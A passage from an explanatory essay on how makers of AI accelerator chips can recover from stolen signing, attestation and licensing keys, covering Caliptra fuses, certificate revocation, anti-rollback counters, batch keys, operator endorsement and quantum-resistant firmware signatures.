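A Caliptra chip with a hash of its owner's keys in the fuses rejects firmware signed only by the chipmaker, so a thief would need keys from both companies. If those fuses are empty, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware bundle at start-up and records it in the chip's certificates. A thief could then supply a different key, but a verifier with the correct key for comparison could detect the substitution. Owner signing also gives the owner a signing key to guard, and an owner that lost every key covered by the fuses could not update the chips.

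#### Who has adopted Caliptra?

No public source seems to name an AI accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. The closest is Google's 2024 statement that it was building Caliptra into chips it designs and working with suppliers of other chips, including GPUs, according to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*. The chips Google designs could include its TPUs, but Google didn't name them in that statement. Around 2022, SemiAnalysis gathered from engineers that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in processors, network chips and storage controllers for their data centres. If they enforce that, Nvidia and AMD have a strong commercial reason to comply.

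#### Would openness make stolen designs worthless?

Caliptra's source code is public, so a thief gains nothing by stealing it from a chipmaker. The maker's complete chip design would still be valuable, because it shows how Caliptra connects to the rest of the chip and may contain a secret key. An accelerator also relies on many protections outside Caliptra, such as memory isolation and encrypted links, and their designs usually remain secret.

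Publishing also lets honest researchers look for flaws, ideally before a factory makes the chips. But because chipmakers share Caliptra's design, a flaw in its read-only code could affect several of them at once. Publishing a design also does not prove that the factory followed it. For the off-switch, Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

### Revoking certificates online

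How quickly a chipmaker can recover from a theft depends on where the matching public key is stored. The chipmaker can replace a key on its own server within hours. It can retire a key listed in a chip's fuses if it planned for that, but it cannot change a key in the chip's wiring.

If one chip's identity key leaks, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate through an online service like Nvidia's. Recovery is harder if a thief steals a provisioning authority's key, because the maker has never seen the certificates the thief issues with it and cannot list them for revocation. The maker has to revoke the authority's own certificate, which also disqualifies every genuine chip that authority certified. If the maker recorded each chip's public key, it can certify the same keys under a new authority without replacing any hardware. But the chips, or the software that handles certificates for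 them, must be able to present the new certificates. In Caliptra's design, the factory certificate is not renewable, and CHIPS Alliance recommends storing its signature in fuses.

Owners can prepare for a theft by certifying their chips themselves. CHIPS Alliance's 2026 conference programme includes a talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a common method for data-centre operators and their tenants to install their own certificates, independent of those from the factory. The method already works through messages that each maker defines, and the engineers expect it to be included in the next version of the protocol that devices use for attestation. An operator that had installed its own certificates before a theft could still use them to recognise its existing chips. It would still need the maker's assurance, or careful delivery checks, to trust new ones.

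### Retiring a signing key by fuse

Caliptra avoids MSI's problem by giving the maker spare signing keys. According to CHIPS Alliance, the fuses allow four elliptic-curve keys, plus either four keys for the ML-DSA signature scheme or 32 for LMS. Each key has a fuse that retires it.

Suppose a thief copies key 1. The maker signs new firmware with key 2, owners install it, and the chips set the fuse that revokes key 1. The chips then reject everything signed with key 1, including the maker's own old releases. This works only if the thief did not also take key 2, so storing all the spare keys in one HSM would defeat their purpose. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the LMS keys in several HSMs that are far apart.

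Before any replaceable firmware runs, Caliptra's read-only code records which of the maker's keys approved that firmware. A customer who checks this record could refuse to deal with chips that had started up with firmware approved by key 1, even if their operator had not yet blown the fuses that retire the key.

### Minimum firmware versions

If one release contains a mistake, the maker can raise the minimum version that its chips accept, which is less drastic than retiring a key. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* distinguishes the version a chip is running from the minimum in its fuses. A release might be version 10 but set the minimum at 7. Operators could then go back to versions 7 to 9 if version 10 caused problems, and a later release could block those versions once everyone trusted version 10.

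Each step sets at least one more fuse, so a 32-bit counter allows at most 32 steps. Nobody can undo a mistaken increase, and a second-hand buyer inherits the minimum the last owner set. The design also includes a fuse, intended for development chips, that permanently turns the protection off. CHIPS Alliance says that factories must never set this fuse on chips for sale and that the read-only code should check for this.

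Minimum versions do not stop a thief who has the signing key, and the thief could also misuse them. In this design the signed firmware requests the new minimum, so a thief could presumably request the highest one. The chip would then reject the maker's current releases. The maker could issue new firmware with the highest number, but could never again raise the minimum to block a flawed version on that chip.

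If a running chip switches from firmware version A to a malicious version B and then to a repaired version C, a measurement of its current firmware shows only C. Caliptra also keeps a cumulative measurement of every version the chip has run since its last cold boot. A customer can use it to detect that the chip has run B and reject the chip until its operator cold-boots it.

### Renewing attestation keys after a flaw

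A software flaw may expose an attestation key but leave the deeper secret behind it safe. Intel and AMD can then renew the key on chips they have already sold. Intel calls its process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and code that a protection relies on. In outline:

1. Intel releases repaired microcode or firmware with a higher security version.
2. The updated processor derives a new certification key from its root secrets and the new version.
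3. Intel's service supplies a certificate for that key. Intel issues a separate certificate for each security level.
4. Intel marks the old level as out of date, and verifiers can reject reports from it.

The last step is up to the verifier. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* says that whoever verifies a report decides which checks to make. A customer that accepts out-of-date processors, perhaps to avoid losing service during an update, would also accept forgeries made with the leaked key.

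AMD's versioned keys rely on the same principle. Renewing a key doesn't help if the attacker has the root secret, as Shen and Qin did on AMD's Milan processors, or if the flaw is in the hardware. After TEE.fail, Intel could give a processor a new key, but an attacker with the same equipment could extract that one too.

Owners of Caliptra chips can also respond to a theft by using the second identity, which is based on randomness they add themselves. Each chip has room for only two such additions, and a second-hand buyer may find that earlier owners have used both. These identities have no revocation service of their own, so CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the ones they accept.

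### Offline chips and uncooperative owners

Revoking a certificate online changes which chips verifiers trust, but it does not change how a chip runs. A chip training a model in an isolated building would not receive the revocation, and receiving it would not affect the training. Fuses do change the chip's behaviour, but the maker has to deliver the change as signed firmware, and the owner decides whether to install it.

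A cloud company usually has a reason to cooperate because its customers can check Caliptra's certificates, which list the running firmware version and the minimum version set in the chip's fuses, and take their data elsewhere if either is too low. A smuggler or a government training its own models has no such customers and can keep running firmware signed with a stolen key for the life of the chip.

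An expiry date would not solve this, because an isolated chip generally has no tamper-proof clock. A licence that runs out would stop the chip, but would bring back the danger that the licensing key is stolen or destroyed. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export licensing, and having owners prove through attestation that they raised the minimum version. That could persuade companies that want to buy more chips, but not smugglers.

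The table shows what a maker can repair, assuming that owners and verifiers cooperate.

| Stolen secret | Remedy for existing chips | When only new chips would help |
|---|---|---|
| Online attestation service's key | Replace the key and revoke its certificate | Never |
| Key for reference measurements | Revoke its certificate and sign the files again | Never |
| Provisioning authority's key | Revoke its certificate and certify the genuine chips again | If the chips cannot present new certificates |
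| Root authority's key | Install a new root in every verifier and reissue the certificates below it | If the chips cannot present new certificates |
| Firmware-signing key | Retire it by fuse and use a spare | If there is no spare, or the thief took them all |
| Attestation key for one firmware version | Repair the firmware and certify a new key | If the flaw is in the hardware |
| Database of device secrets | Register new identities based on the owners' own randomness | If the chips cannot create such identities |
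| Firmware encryption key, source code or designs | Repair any flaws through firmware updates | If a flaw is in read-only code or circuits |
| Licensing key whose public half is in the chip's wiring | None | Always |

### Separate keys for each batch

If a maker cannot replace a key, it can at least limit how many chips depend on it. Petrie recommends separate authorisation keys for different batches of chips with the embedded off-switch.

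If 100,000 chips share one authorisation key, a thief who copies it can license all of them. If the maker instead divides the chips into 100 batches of 1,000, each with its own key, a thief who copies one key can license only 1,000 chips, or 1% of the total.

The gain is smaller than it looks if each extra key gives thieves another chance. Suppose that each key, wherever it is, has an independent 1% chance of theft. With one key, the expected number of exposed chips is $0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000$. With 100 keys it is $100 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000$, which is also 1,000. The chance of losing at least one key rises from 1% to

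$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Batching therefore replaces a rare disaster with more frequent small losses. That is worthwhile for controls on AI chips, because Petrie aims to stop anyone from unlocking more than 10,000 chips at a time. A thief would need at least ten batch keys to reach that number, and under the same assumptions the chance of losing ten is less than one in 10 million.

Those assumptions fail if the keys are stored together. An intruder who can use an HSM containing all 100 keys can license all 100,000 chips, as before. Batching also adds work, because the authoriser has to track which key goes with which chip. Putting the keys in the wiring means changing part of the pattern from which the factory prints the circuits for each batch. Fuses would be much cheaper, though Petrie prefers wiring. Batch keys for firmware would be easier to install, since secure boot usually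 relies on fuses already, but the maker would have to sign each release 100 times.

### Proof of who operates the machine

An attestation report does not identify the machine's operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that if someone ran Google's published start-up firmware on an Intel server in a basement, the report would look just like one from Google's data centre.

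Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is meant to fill this gap. Each Intel report contains an identifier for the platform, and the operator signs a separate statement that it controls that platform. A customer who requires both would reject a fake processor identity created with a stolen Intel key, because no trusted operator would have endorsed it. The thief would also have to steal the operator's key.

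The endorsement could also help after someone extracts a key from a real processor. The operator can reset the machine to its factory state, which gives it a new identifier, and endorse only the new one. Forged reports under the old identifier would then fail, but until the operator discovers the extraction, they would still carry an endorsed identifier. The scheme offers no protection if the operator is the attacker.

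When the essay appeared in 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft's Azure already adds its own certificate to show that a machine is in its cloud, but according to the essay, this makes the evidence more complicated and harder for outsiders to check. Proof of Cloud, a project backed by several blockchain networks, sends human witnesses to confirm which company controls a processor. This doesn't require the operator's signature, but visiting every processor in a large fleet is impractical.

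#### Using more than one maker's root

Requiring evidence from two chipmakers helps only if both vouch for the same thing. Apple's two-vendor rule for Private Cloud Compute meets that condition. An ordinary confidential GPU server does not, because Intel vouches for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU, so a thief may need to steal from only one of them.

A separate security chip beside the accelerator, such as an OpenTitan chip, could independently check the accelerator's firmware if the security chip came from another company and had its own keys. It adds cost and another supplier to trust, and a fault in it can stop the whole machine from starting. It also has to be on the board when the server ships, so a maker cannot add it after a theft.

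### Firmware signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate RSA and elliptic-curve private keys from their public keys. An attacker with such a computer could then sign firmware as if they had stolen the maker's signing key. A maker has to prepare years in advance, because a chip's read-only code can check only the signature schemes that its designers included. Hashes are much less vulnerable, so the key hashes in the fuses should remain safe.

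Caliptra pairs its elliptic-curve signature with one of two quantum-resistant schemes, so the chip still has some protection if someone finds a weakness in the newer mathematics. The sizes in Caliptra's specification show the cost:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA, 384-bit) | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Yes |
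| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes |

A few extra kilobytes hardly matter in a firmware file of many megabytes. The greater difficulty with LMS is keeping track of its keys. It relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well, but each signature uses up a one-time key. Caliptra's version groups these keys into trees of

$$2^{15} = 32{,}768$$

and the maker can have 32 trees, or about a million signatures in all. If an HSM ever uses the same one-time key for two different files, an attacker may be able to forge a third. Restoring a module from an old backup could cause exactly this mistake, because the backup would not record which keys the module had used since. With trees in several HSMs, a maker that loses one module can move to another tree instead of restoring a backup. ML-DSA avoids this bookkeeping but has larger keys and relies on newer mathematics.

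CHIPS Alliance notes that US government guidance called for LMS by 2025, and Caliptra has offered ML-DSA since version 2.0. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP checks the GSP's first firmware with a 3,072-bit RSA key, which a large quantum computer could break. Nvidia might be able to change that check by updating the FSP's own firmware. But read-only code checks the FSP's firmware, and Nvidia has not published which signature schemes that code accepts.
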